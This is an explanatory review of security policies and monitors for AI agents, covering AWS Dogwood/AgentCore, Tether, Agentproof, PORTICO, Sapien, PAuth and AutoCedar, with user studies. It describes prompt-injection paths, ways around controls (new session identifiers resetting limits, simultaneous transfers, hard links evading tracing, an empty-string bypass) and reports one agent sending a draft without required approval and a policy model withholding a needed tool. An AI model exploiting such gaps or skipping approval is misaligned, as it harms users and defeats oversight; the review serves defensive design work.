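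2. The assistant calls `send_email` with the same address and sentence. AgentCore finds a matching response from the past hour and allows the call.
3. Small print in an invoice persuades the assistant to send the sentence to a different address. No response matches, so AgentCore refuses.
4. Two hours later, the assistant tries to send the original message again. The approval is too old, and AgentCore refuses.

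The firm also needs an ordinary permit for `approve_message`. Without it, AgentCore would deny the request for approval and record an error, and this condition never matches an error.

The policy still allows more than the narrow invoice grant did, because the assistant can send the approved message many times within the hour. AWS has a pattern for single-use approvals that uses the operator `since` to require that no message has gone out since the latest approval. Other operators count earlier calls or add up their amounts.

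Conditions on an agent's earlier actions can look stricter than they are. In another AWS example, an agent may transfer money only to an account that it looked up in the past hour, which stops it from inventing an account number. But a second policy allows every lookup. If the lookup tool covers an attacker's account, the attacker could inject an instruction to look up that account and then transfer money to it, and the policies would allow the theft.

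### What Dogwood gives up

Cedar's automated analysis does not cover temporal conditions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. If an administrator changes the hour in the invoice policy to a day, the grant becomes broader, but the tools that compare Cedar policies can't report it.

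Some analysis should still be possible. InfoQ explains that Dogwood turns each temporal condition into a field and fills it in from the history before Cedar evaluates the request. A solver could leave that field unknown and check whether either value permits a forbidden request, which is the union check described earlier. This is a deduction, and AWS does not document such a check.

The check would report that the invoice policy lets the assistant write to strangers. This would be correct, and would exceed a ceiling of staff and the accountant, because the bookkeeper could approve a message to anyone. But the check would wrongly report the same problem for a policy that allowed messages only to people found in the staff directory, because the solver would have no access to the directory's contents.

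Dogwood also needs a reliable log, and evaluation can take longer as the log grows. AWS's open-source interpreter is for experiments. According to InfoQ, a firm would have to add features such as trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage before relying on it. The log is sensitive because it contains the inputs to the tools. In AgentCore, a condition can look back at most 24 hours, so it can't enforce a limit of one message per month.

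A rule that works when an agent makes calls one after another can fail when it makes them at the same time. InfoQ repeats an example from AWS in which an agent with a \$5,000 limit makes three simultaneous transfers of \$2,000. A policy that adds up responses allows all three because no transfer has finished, while one that adds up requests blocks the third.

The pattern for single-use approvals probably has the same weakness. It checks whether an earlier message has been completed, so two messages sent together after one approval would both pass. The firm could count requests instead, but then a message that failed because of a mail server error would use up the allowance, as happens in Agenra.

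A session's history is lost when the session ends. The caller chooses the session's identifier, so it can reset a limit on the number of calls by starting a new session under a new identifier. AWS warns that such a limit is therefore "not a security control against a determined caller". The harness should choose the identifier and keep it away from the model. Adding or changing a temporal policy also ends every open session.

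Losing the history makes a permit rule that requires an earlier approval stricter, because the agent has to ask again, but it weakens a forbid rule that depends on an earlier call. For example, if a rule blocks all email after the assistant has opened the payroll, a new session removes the block even though the payroll may still be in the model's conversation.

### Proofs about sequences of any length

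Dogwood records calls and their results but does not label files. If an agent copies the payroll to a second file and then to a third, a Dogwood policy has to describe each step, so it can follow the data only through a fixed number of copies. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and describes a monitor that labels each file and updates the labels whenever data moves.

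Tether is for agents that use a shell. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back network traffic, and records the requests the command makes to the operating system. It uses these requests to work out a sequence of simpler actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the command's changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

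In the running example, an agent may upload a public report but not the company's inventory, which has the label "Sensitive". It uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first. The copy changed the report's label according to the rule

$$\sigma'(d) = \sigma(s) \sqcup \mathit{loc}(d)$$

where $\sigma(s)$ is the label of the source, $\mathit{loc}(d)$ is a label on the destination's folder, and $\sqcup$ takes the least restrictive label that covers both. The rule applies to every copy, so a longer chain of temporary files makes no difference.

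Sistla and colleagues wrote both the policy language and the monitor in Lean, which makes it possible to prove statements about a policy before an agent runs. Someone describes a bad state, for example one where secret data has entered the model's conversation. For a policy $\Pi$ and a starting state $S_0$, the theorem is that no sequence of actions $\bar{a}$ leads there:

$$\forall \bar{a}, \; \lnot\, \mathit{bad}\bigl(\mathrm{exec}_\Pi(S_0, \bar{a})\bigr)$$

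The proof uses induction, which roughly means that the starting state must be safe and each action the policy allows must lead from one safe state to another. A language model drafts the proof and Lean checks it, so a mistake by the model cannot produce a false theorem. If the policy is faulty, the model looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the unsafe state.

This static check counts a policy as overbroad if it allows a bad state, taking into account history and the movement of data. Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties for a policy with 24 rules, including that secret data never leaves the local network and that the agent cannot gain administrator rights after reading untrusted data. As with other checks on labels, the guarantee about secret data covers payroll data only if someone has marked it as secret.

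Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two sets of coding and system administration tasks, and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy as text | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 |

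The perfect score covers only runs whose actions Tether can model, and it can't model background processes or databases. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by testing it on runs from the benchmarks, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new tasks. They estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other can be judged only by reading content, such as harmful code in a file that the agent was allowed to edit.

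The theorems apply to the simplified actions, not the shell. When Sistla and colleagues had a model attack the system, early versions of the system failed because the tracing missed some ways of moving data, such as hard links, which give one file a second name. The attacks' success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions. Adding a missing case to the tracer fixes that gap permanently, but nobody could have found the gap from the proofs.

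Tether also has to be conservative about what counts as read. If the invoice assistant searches every file on the drive for the word "November", the search opens the payroll, so Tether treats the payroll as read even if nothing from it appeared in the results. It may then block the email to Alice. Searches like this caused 17 of the 74 false alarms.

### Checking a workflow before it runs

Some agents follow a fixed plan in which a developer has specified which steps can follow each step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks such plans without running them. The tool extracts a graph from the developer's code, with a node for each step, such as a model call, a tool or a person's decision, and an edge wherever one step can follow another.

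Suppose the invoice workflow adds up the total, then sends large totals to the bookkeeper for approval and small ones straight to `send_email`. To test whether a human step always comes before `send_email`, Agentproof removes every human step from the graph and checks whether `send_email` is still reachable from the start. In this workflow it is reachable through the branch for small totals, and the tool prints that path. A runtime check would reveal the gap only when a small total came up.

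Agentproof also accepts rules about the order of steps. It compiles each rule into an automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as steps occur. Then it explores every reachable pair of workflow step and automaton state. With $|V|$ steps and $|Q|$ states, there are at most $|V| \cdot |Q|$ pairs, so the search is fast and covers loops of any length. If it finds no violation, no path through the graph breaks the rule. It may still report a violation on a path that the real program would never take, because it ignores the conditions on branches.

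One example rule, "Deploy approval", has the form `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. As defined, it fails only if a second deployment happens before an approval. A workflow that deploys once and requests approval afterwards therefore passes. Under the automaton that Xavier and colleagues give, a workflow that deploys once and never requests approval also passes. The language cannot refer to the past, so the test that removes human steps is the better choice for the invoice workflow.

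Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, several with deliberate faults. It found structural faults in 5 and found that 10 had no human step, although some of those 10 did not need one. For one rule, it found a path that lacked the required review and that none of the random test runs had taken. The tool's main weakness is how it reads code. For LangGraph, one of the four supported frameworks, it recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so a step called `humanize_text` would presumably count as a person's approval.

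This kind of check suits a fixed workflow much better than a general assistant. If a model can call any tool at any point, the graph has an edge from the model to every tool and back. The check would then show that the assistant can send mail without approval, which was already obvious.

### Authority that ends with a phase of work

An agent that needs a file for ten minutes may keep access to it for the rest of the day. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that revokes such access for coding agents. A written contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each later grant, and what it may never use.

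In the main example, an agent has to pass a new setting from one source file to another:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
2. It asks to read an unrelated note about packaging. The contract forbids this, and PORTICO refuses.
3. It asks for the second file. The contract lists the file as available on request, so PORTICO issues temporary handles for reading and writing it.
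4. The agent makes its edit, and the tests pass. PORTICO withdraws the handles.
5. The agent tries to use an old handle, and PORTICO refuses.

The event that ends a grant has to come from something other than the model, such as a test that the monitor started. PORTICO ignores the model's own claim that it has finished. PORTICO can't make the model forget, either. If the invoice assistant loses access to the folder once it has the total, it can't reopen an invoice, but it can still repeat what it has read.

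Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks. PORTICO then rejected all 10 attempts to reuse old access, while the other version allowed all 10. The tests are small, and this difference follows almost directly from the design. The tests do show that withdrawing access didn't prevent the agents from finishing these tasks.

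The union check is fairly simple in PORTICO because the contract already lists everything the agent could ever receive. A firm could compare that whole list with a ceiling before the agent starts. This matters because, as Santos-Grueiro notes, the monitor inherits any mistaken expansion in the contract.

### Patterns over calls

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a Google system that writes a new policy for each task. The policy is a pattern for the whole sequence of calls, similar to the regular expressions programmers use to search text. A dot means "then", a plus between two patterns means "or", and a plus after a pattern means "one or more times". Two vertical bars join subtasks whose steps may be interleaved in any way.

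The narrow invoice grant could look like this:

```
(read_file(path=PREDICATE(in_november))@files)+ .
send_email(recipient="alice@example.com",
           text=PREDICATE(states_total))
```

The first line allows any number of reads, as long as `in_november`, a short Python function, accepts each path, and `@files` saves the results. The second line allows one email to Alice, and `states_total` can add up the amounts in the saved files and compare the sum with the email's text. The pattern ends after the email is sent, and Sapien blocks any further calls.

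This pattern covers the recipient, the order, the limit of one message and most of the text. The total, like the address that an agent looks up in Agenra's example, becomes known only during the run, but the policy can still require it. However, the function checks only the files that the assistant read, so if the assistant never opened the twelfth invoice, it could send Alice the sum of the other eleven.

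The steps of some tasks become clear only as the agent works. If a user writes "do the tasks on my to-do list", the first policy allows the agent to fetch the list but leaves later steps unspecified. A model then reads the list and writes the rest of the policy. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the list's contents count as instructions because the user has delegated the choice of tasks to it. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore extend the agent's permissions.

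### Where a model decides

A Python function can't check whether an email is a faithful summary of a document. For such cases, a Sapien policy can send a language model a yes-or-no question, along with only the document and the email. Tiffany and colleagues limit the damage from wrong answers by allowing the model only to narrow what the rest of the policy permits. An attacker who fools the model can change what the summary contains, but the email still goes to the recipient specified in the policy.

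When a model judges whether a condition is met, its answer may change from one run to the next, and injected text in the document can influence it. Such a rule also prevents a useful comparison of two policies, since nobody can list the emails that a model would accept. Python functions already cause much of this difficulty in comparing policies. Tiffany and colleagues chose Python because models write it well, and they evaluate the functions only at runtime. Languages designed for static analysis instead restrict conditions to simple comparisons.

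Their security test assumes that an attacker controls the agent completely and that every question to a model gets the answer the attacker wants. They then check whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. Because the result doesn't depend on the agent's own resistance to injection, the test comes close to measuring directly how broad the policies are. It is not a proof, because some cases depended on a search by another model or on a person's judgment.

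On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on which model wrote the policies. Plain lists of allowed tools, also written for each task, ruled out 83% to 87%. Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and hundreds of tools, was harder because the attacks used tools that the task itself required. There, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, and the lists ruled out 32.4%. Agents with Sapien completed almost as many tasks as agents with no policy.

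Over 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, such as a false statement in a file that the agent had to write. A few came from careless policies. In one, the model misspelled an argument's name and so left the real argument unrestricted. Tiffany and colleagues note that checking the policy against the tool's schema, a simple type check, would have caught this overbroad grant.

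Sapien is also slow. Writing a policy took 43 to 100 seconds on AgentDojo, where most tasks need only a few steps, and accounted for about two thirds of the total time.

### Purpose and social norms

Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of information technology, developed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. It holds that each social setting has norms about when it is appropriate for information to pass from one party to another, so information is not simply private or public. For instance, patients expect a doctor to share their test results with a specialist but not with their employer.

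Judging a transfer of information requires specifying who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is sent. Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle. When the firm sends invoices to Alice, its accountant, the information is about suppliers and their prices, and the terms are that she will use it in confidence to prepare the accounts.

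A permission can express the first four if someone labels the data. The terms are harder to express because they concern what Alice does next. If she also advises a competitor of the suppliers, the same email with the same labels could reveal the suppliers' prices to that competitor. A policy can require the agent to declare "for the accounts" as its purpose, but the declaration has no effect on how Alice uses the prices.

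Tsai and Bagdasarian's Conseca, presented in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), uses the user's purpose to generate a policy, so the policy itself doesn't have to mention that purpose. As Tiffany and colleagues describe it, a model with no access to untrusted content reads the user's request and writes a policy for that request alone. Ordinary code then enforces the policy. For example, a tool for sending money is appropriate when the user wants to refund someone but dangerous when she wants a summary of her inbox, so only the policy for the refund includes the tool. The policy can be a rule about tools and arguments, which a static checker could compare with a ceiling.

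Tsai and Bagdasarian also helped design Sapien, which follows the same approach. Sapien's tests use tool lists that imitate Conseca's style, so the results from those lists do not measure Conseca itself. They do show a problem with deciding by purpose when each tool must be allowed or withheld as a whole. In a task that involved carrying out an emailed to-do list, the model withheld `send_email` because the user had not mentioned sending anything, but the list required a reply, so the task failed.

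In these systems, "purpose" means what the user typed. The user's request to send the invoices to Alice won't include the fact that Alice has a conflict of interest, which the user may not know. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien does not check whether a request is benign. A policy can therefore match the request exactly and still violate a norm that matters to the suppliers.

### Whether a list of attributes can be enough

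One could try to capture norms by adding more attributes to the policy. Suppose the firm allows invoices to go to its accountant, Alice. She resigns, but her old address still works for a day, so the firm adds a condition that the recipient must currently hold the job. Later her successor comes under investigation for fraud, so the firm adds a condition about investigations. Soon afterwards, a court orders the firm to preserve certain invoices and show them to no one.

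The general argument is that for any finite list of attributes, two cases can match on every attribute but differ in some other fact that makes one of them inappropriate. A policy based on those attributes then has to treat both cases alike, as in DelegateGuard's proof about secret and harmless messages.

The claim that such a pair exists for every list rests on examples, not a proof. It is convincing for an assistant that handles all of a person's correspondence, but less so for a program that does one narrow job, where the firm may be able to list the facts that matter or may decide that its written rule is the norm. The argument also doesn't show how often the troublesome cases occur, and a policy that is wrong once in ten years may be good enough for invoices.

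In practice, the policy doesn't need to draw an exact line between appropriate and inappropriate calls. It can allow calls that are clearly appropriate, forbid those that are clearly not, and refer the rest to a person. The bookkeeper knows that Alice has resigned, even though no attribute records it, but she can use that knowledge only if the system refers the call to her. If "email to the accountant" is on the list of clearly appropriate calls, the message goes to the old address without her reviewing it. The list therefore has to be drawn up cautiously, and choosing what goes on it still requires a judgment about what is appropriate.

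People also get tired of being asked. Tether blocked 4.7% of harmless runs. If it referred those to a person instead, and one run in a thousand were an attack, the person would face about 47 false alarms for each real attack. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that most blocked runs would be harmless because attacks are rare. Someone who has approved 47 requests in a row may well approve the next without reading it.

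For this reason, Sapien explains each refusal to the agent and lets it try another way. On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refused calls led to a later call the policy allowed, mostly because the task depended on the refused call, such as a payment, and there was no other way to make it. Tiffany and colleagues suggest asking separately for confirmation when an action is risky or hard to undo.

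This works better when there are fewer such actions. The invoice assistant sends one message a month, so the bookkeeper could read every message, along with the recipient's name and the files it draws on. A coding agent that runs hundreds of commands a day would need a policy that allows or blocks nearly all of them without human review.

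## Where the specification of a task's permissions comes from

A policy that decides hundreds of commands a day without human review needs an author. The statement of needs or intent that a checker relies on can come from an administrator, from the user, from a model that reads the task, or from records of past use. Each source tends to make different mistakes:

| Source | Typical excess | Typical omission | What a type or logic check would notice |
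|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Everything the role ever uses | An unusual task | A misspelled tool, but not a ceiling that is too high |
| User | A vague rule, then a hasty approval | A ban that also blocks part of the task | Two rules that conflict, but not a rule that suits the task badly |
| Model that reads the task | A permission that merely sounds relevant | A step the request doesn't mention | An invented tool, or excess above a separate ceiling |
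| Records of past use | Old habits and mistakes | Anything new | Excess above a separate ceiling |

### Ceilings for a whole role

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* measures how much excess permission remains when administrators set permissions by role. It uses 600 tasks at an imaginary company with six departments. For each task, a model chose the permissions that task needs from a list of 15, which includes reading a database and sending external email. An independent expert's labels agreed closely with the model's. The riskiest permissions count for three points each, the middle group for two and the rest for one, so an agent with all 15 scores 31.

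A ceiling for each department reduced the average score to 22.35, and adding a model that predicted each task's permissions reduced it to 4.85. Most of what a role allows is therefore excess for any single task. Only 5 of the 600 tasks needed permissions outside their department's ceiling.

Rules against dangerous combinations did not fix the problems with the ceilings. Applied without the model's predictions, they reduced three departments' scores by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which did not use both halves of the combination. For example, 28 of the 90 data analysis tasks lost web access because the department's ceiling also let agents read uploaded files, which those tasks never did. A correct rule about combinations can remove a permission that a task needs if the grant it is applied to is too broad.

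### Predictions from the task's text

The same study compared three ways of predicting permissions from a task's description. It used 500 tasks for training or examples and tested the predictions on the other 100:

| Predictor | Tasks with an unneeded permission | Tasks missing a needed one |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies and a simple statistical model | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on the 500 tasks | 23% | 21% |
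| Claude Haiku 4.5, shown six examples | 42% | 11% |

The two language models made about equally good predictions overall, but Haiku granted permissions more readily. An operator can require more confidence before granting a permission, which reduces unneeded grants but leaves more tasks without a permission they need. At RoBERTa's strictest setting, average precision rose to 0.941, but 27% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. No setting met the standard for deployment that the study had set in advance, which was precision of at least 0.90 and omissions in fewer than 10% of tasks.

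At the setting the study recommends for RoBERTa, neither the departments' ceilings nor the rules about combinations caught any unneeded permissions, because the department could legitimately hold every one of them. Comparing the predictions with the ceilings removed a permission from only two of the 100 tasks, and both tasks needed it. The rules about combinations removed nothing.

Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the remaining excess, weighted by risk. The study attributes this to the list of permissions, which doesn't distinguish sensitive data from harmless data. Splitting that permission would make a wrong guess less dangerous, but it wouldn't obviously help the model recognise when a task doesn't need the database.

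All the task descriptions in this experiment were honest. According to the study, an attacker who can alter a description can get the classifier to grant more permissions. Conseca and CapScope reduce this risk by keeping file contents and other untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy or ceiling.

### Specific operations instead of whole tools

A correct prediction that a task needs `send_email` doesn't specify the recipient or the text. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose authorizing only the specific operations a task implies, such as a transfer of \$100 to Bob, instead of the whole `transfer` operator. Submitting the task counts as authorizing those operations, so the user doesn't write a permission.

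The difficulty is that some arguments become known only during the task. PAuth handles them with two devices:

- An "NL slice" is a symbolic description of the calls that a service should expect. PAuth derives it from the user's request and the results of earlier steps.
- An "envelope" holds an argument's value together with a record of where the value came from, so the service can check that it results from a legitimate calculation.

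For the invoice task, the slice could require one email to Alice that states the sum of the amounts in November's invoices. The envelope around the total would record which invoices were used to calculate it. If the assistant tried to send a different number, the mail service could detect that the number's origin didn't match the slice.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype on AgentDojo. It completed every ordinary task without asking for further permissions, and it raised a warning in every test with an injected operation. They take these results as evidence that its reasoning about permissions is precise.

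However, each attack added a spurious operation to an otherwise normal task. Such an operation is easier to detect if PAuth has interpreted the task correctly, so the tests are weaker evidence of what happens when it misinterprets one. Suppose the user means invoices dated in November, but the slice describes those that arrived in November. The assistant would add up the wrong invoices, the envelope would correctly record their origin, and the service would accept the email.

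### Rules written by users

Users know what they meant, which is a good reason to let them write an agent's permissions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether this improves protection against overreach with 113 people who had no professional software background. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven, such as buying a \$25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks.

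Yan compared three designs. In one, 34 participants approved or refused every action. In another, a model approved eight actions automatically and left ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to 44 participants. In the third, 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

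Participants who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 59.6% for those who decided every action and 53.9% for those who shared the work with a model. After adjustment, the rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than those who worked with a model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

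The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which postpones the decision. The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions between them:

| Rule | Overreaching actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

Omissions were much rarer. The "never" rules blocked 11 required actions out of 385. Every action in the private information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no required actions there, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

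An approval isn't necessarily a mistake, because Yan defined overreach by what the task required. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and all 31 rule-writers who were asked about it said yes. They may simply have wanted the call. Even without that call, rule-writers approved 61% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 32% in the group that decided everything. Selection could explain part of this difference, since people who chose "never" for a category weren't asked about it. Other approvals are harder to explain away. In 56 cases, participants had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a certain action, but their rule was "ask". They approved 24 of those actions.

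The experiment had no real money or data at stake, and its four broad categories gave participants little room to write precise rules. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, although the original random sample gave a similar result. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but it did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules.

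A type checker would find nothing wrong with these rules. A logic check can treat "ask" as if the user might approve anything, as the union check for contexts does. For the 16 participants who chose "ask" in all four categories, this check would report that the assistant could take any action in those categories. The report would be correct, but it wouldn't predict which requests those participants would approve.

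Rules about consequences also need labels that connect them to tools. Yan built a program that asks a model to label each tool from its name, description and schema, but used fixed, checked labels in the user study. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user lowered the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%.

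### Predictions from past decisions

If people are poor at writing rules, a program could infer the rules from their earlier choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 participants which personal data a future assistant could share in scenarios including health, finance and entertainment. They then predicted decisions by combining a language model, which received a person's earlier decisions as examples, with collaborative filtering, which drew on the decisions of people with similar preferences.

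The combined method predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. With no history for the person, accuracy was 66.9%, and a history of one to four queries improved it by 10.8%. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the method decided only high-confidence cases, and the user would decide the rest.

How often the predictor wrongly allows or wrongly refuses access matters more here than its overall accuracy. Wu and colleagues report a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2%. If a positive prediction means allowing access, users would have refused 7.2% of the permissions the predictor granted, and it withheld 14.8% of those they would have granted. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that users allowed access in about 70% of cases, and that the predictor would have allowed about 15% of the accesses they wanted to refuse. A program that always allowed access would have been right about 70% of the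 time, slightly more often than the predictor without any history.

A permission that matches past decisions may still cover data the task doesn't need. Wu and colleagues found that participants often gave too much or too little permission. A predictor trained on the approvals in Yan's experiment could learn to buy lounge passes. A grant based on an agent's log can also be too broad or too narrow, and comparing it with the last approved grant wouldn't reveal either fault, since that grant reflects the same history.

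### Turning sentences into Cedar

An administrator or a user often starts with a rule in plain language. In autoformalization, a program, usually a language model, translates such text into a formal language. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for Cedar. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, fans may stream a track after its release, and the app denies everything else.

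AutoCedar works through the text as follows:

1. A model proposes a schema in small pieces, such as an attribute that links an album to a band. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece.
2. The model works out which requests each sentence governs. Being in the band and being the producer are separate ways to qualify for a download, while the embargo restricts both. If the text doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.
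3. The model translates each sentence into a short Cedar condition, which the reviewer compares with the original.
4. Ordinary code combines the approved conditions into floors, which are requests the final policy must allow, and ceilings.
5. The model writes the final policy, and Cedar's solver compares it with the floors and ceilings.

For each type of request, let $L$ be everything the floors require and $U$ everything the ceilings permit. The grant $G$ passes if

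$$L \subseteq G \subseteq U$$

The left half catches missing permissions, which a ceiling alone can't do.

If the policy fails, the solver produces a request that shows why, and AutoCedar tells the model whether to tighten or loosen the policy. For instance, when Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule by hand, the solver found a request in which a producer outside the band downloads a track under embargo. AutoCedar sent the model that request with an instruction to tighten the conditions. In another run, on requirements for conference software, the first policy stopped reviewers from reading their own submitted reviews. The model loosened it, and the second version passed all 79 checks.

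This feedback works well when the target is already correct. On 100 tasks where Vatsa and colleagues supplied the floors and ceilings, the model solved 84 in a single attempt, 94 when it could revise its work using Cedar's own messages, and all 100 with AutoCedar's messages. The target stays fixed, so the model can't pass by weakening it.

### A well-typed translation that is too broad

The sentence "Band members may download any track" has a tempting translation that gives each user a role and checks it. Leaving the embargo aside, the policy would be:

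```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"downloadTrack",
  resource
) when {
  principal.role == "band member"
};
```

Suppose the reviewer approves the role attribute and this condition. The checks then go as follows:

1. The schema declares `role` as a string, so the comparison has the right types.
2. The solver finds a request that the policy allows, such as a download by the drummer in the musician's band. The condition is therefore satisfiable.
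3. It also finds a request that the policy denies, such as a download by a fan, so the policy doesn't allow everything.
4. Every user has a role, so the condition never causes an error.
5. AutoCedar builds the floor and the ceiling from the approved condition, so the policy satisfies both.

The drummer in any other band can now download the album too. If the app has 200 bands with four members each, the sentence was meant to let four people download the tracks, and the policy lets 800 people do so. A correct condition has to follow the connection from the track to its own band:

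```
resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)
```

The model produced this version when Vatsa and colleagues ran the example. They present the role as a possible misreading and note that no later check could detect it, so the reviewer has to catch it in the schema. The reviewer needs to take some care, because the phrase "band member" appears in both the sentence and the faulty condition.

To find out how often such errors occur, Vatsa and colleagues used 200 cases for which they had a correct policy and schema. They gave a model the schema and a plain-language description. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar finished 197 policies, and all of them passed its own checks. Nineteen of those were still wrong because their targets were wrong. Sixteen targets required access that the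 correct policy denied, two excluded access that it allowed, and one did both.

The errors in the targets therefore led mostly to overbroad grants, and the solver certified all of them. A model wrote the descriptions from structured specifications, so they were more explicit than ordinary requirements, and real documents would probably cause more mistakes. A model can also do the reviewing, and Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers.

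A vague schema can hide errors by making requests easy to express. When a model wrote a policy and schema directly from a healthcare application's requirements, they could express 189 of 208 test requests but decided only 51 correctly. Vatsa and colleagues attribute this to the schema's generic resources and broad actions, which lost distinctions that the rules depended on. AutoCedar could express only 181 requests but decided 179 of them correctly.

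AutoCedar also checks only the kinds of action that the requirements mention. If the musician's text never mentions deleting tracks and the model adds a permission to delete them, no floor or ceiling will reject that permission.

### Translation without a reviewed target

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate longer documents with less review. A model writes Cedar policies from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a written policy. Cedar's tools then check the Cedar policies for syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second model judges whether the Cedar policies match the original text. The solver has no approved set of requests to compare with the policies.

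Mondl and colleagues tried this on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had written the policy with a model's help and programmed 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues covered more of the rules, then replayed recorded runs to count how many their policies would block. On ordinary tasks with typed tools, the policies would have blocked 79 of the 84 runs in which an agent tried to write to a patient's record.

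Such a high figure could mean that the agents broke the rules constantly or that the policies were too strict. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage but not whether agents could still do their work. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before it writes anything. A live agent might respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, which is impossible in a recorded run.

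The published policies could also be too broad, because they start with a rule that permits everything and then forbid particular calls. If the model misses a requirement, the agent keeps access that the requirement would have forbidden. If the policies denied everything by default, a missed permit would make a task fail, and someone would probably notice.

One published rule is meant to stop an agent from retrieving clinical data without identifying a patient. It searches the call's arguments for the text `"patient_id":null`, but an agent could send an empty string instead. That call wouldn't match the pattern, so the general permit would allow it unless another rule or the tool itself blocked it. Type checking wouldn't catch this gap, because the schema declares the arguments as a single string and a text search on a string is well typed.

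### How much of this is in use

Most of these ideas have not reached consumer products in a form that outsiders can check. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 systems that let permissions differ between users, of which 20 come from research papers and one is an open-source project. It includes Progent and the method for predicting data-access decisions, but not products like AgentCore, where an administrator sets the policy.

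Eleven of the 21 systems formalize their policies to some degree. Some use typed languages or logical rules, and others label data as public or private. Twelve enforce policies with ordinary code or the user's own decisions instead of a model's judgment. Twelve try to spare users from writing detailed rules, including six that accept plain language and five others that predict a policy without asking for one. No system does all three.

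None of the surveyed systems has a proof that its code enforces the policy correctly. Two have formal analyses of their design, but these don't cover the code. The survey does not include L3M or Tether, which have machine-checked proofs about parts of their enforcement.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These products mostly asked the user to approve each action or let a model decide whether to allow it. With the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting, the agent did not always request approval and once created an email draft without asking. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser. Codex had a clear switch for automatic review, but it applied to every tool in the session. Because the products' code is not public, they could not determine whether any product used a formal policy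 internally.

Coding agents have somewhat more developed permission controls. Yan notes that Claude Code accepts "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules for commands, file paths and web domains, and that Codex has fixed policies and a sandbox. Users can set precise limits with these controls, but they have to work out which permissions a task needs.

Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. In Claude Cowork, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder from an old session. Two of the research systems update their policies whenever a user approves or refuses an action but don't let the user reverse the update, so one hasty approval can become a standing permission.
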